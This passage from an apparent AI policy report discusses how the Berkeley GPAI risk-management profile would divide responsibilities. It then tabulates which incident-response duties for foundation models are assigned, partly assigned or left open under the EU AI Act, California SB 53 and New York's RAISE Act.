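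The voluntary *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests another way to divide the work. It recommends that an organisation take on a task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. Under this principle, Hugging Face would have had to warn the makers of the Stable Diffusion derivatives it hosted. The principle also covers tasks that nobody thought to list. But companies that already shift responsibility to one another could also argue about who is better placed to act, so it would work best with a regulator to settle disputes.

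### Which duties now have an owner

The table compares the nine duties with the binding rules on models. "Partly" means a rule covers only some models or some of the work. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code, which is voluntary but is the main way to comply with the Act.

| Duty | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that an incident is serious enough to act on | Partly: developers set risk limits, and the Commission can order action | Partly: defines what to report, not when to withdraw a model | Partly: same limit |
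| Settle who the developer is | Assigned: whoever puts the model on the market under its own name | Partly: whoever used enough computing power to train it | Partly: covers only large developers |
| Find the makers of derivative models and warn them | Partly: documentation for companies that build on the model, with an exemption for many open models | Open | Open |
| Coordinate removal across hubs | Open | Open | Open |
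| Enforce the licence | Open | Open | Open |
| Act by a deadline | Partly: 2 to 15 days to report, none to remove a model | Partly: 15 days to report, or 24 hours in an emergency | Partly: 72 hours to report |
| Pay for the work | Open | Open | Open |
| Look after a model whose developer has left | Open | Open | Open |
| Check datasets, donated computing power and platforms | Partly: developers summarise their training data | Open | Open |
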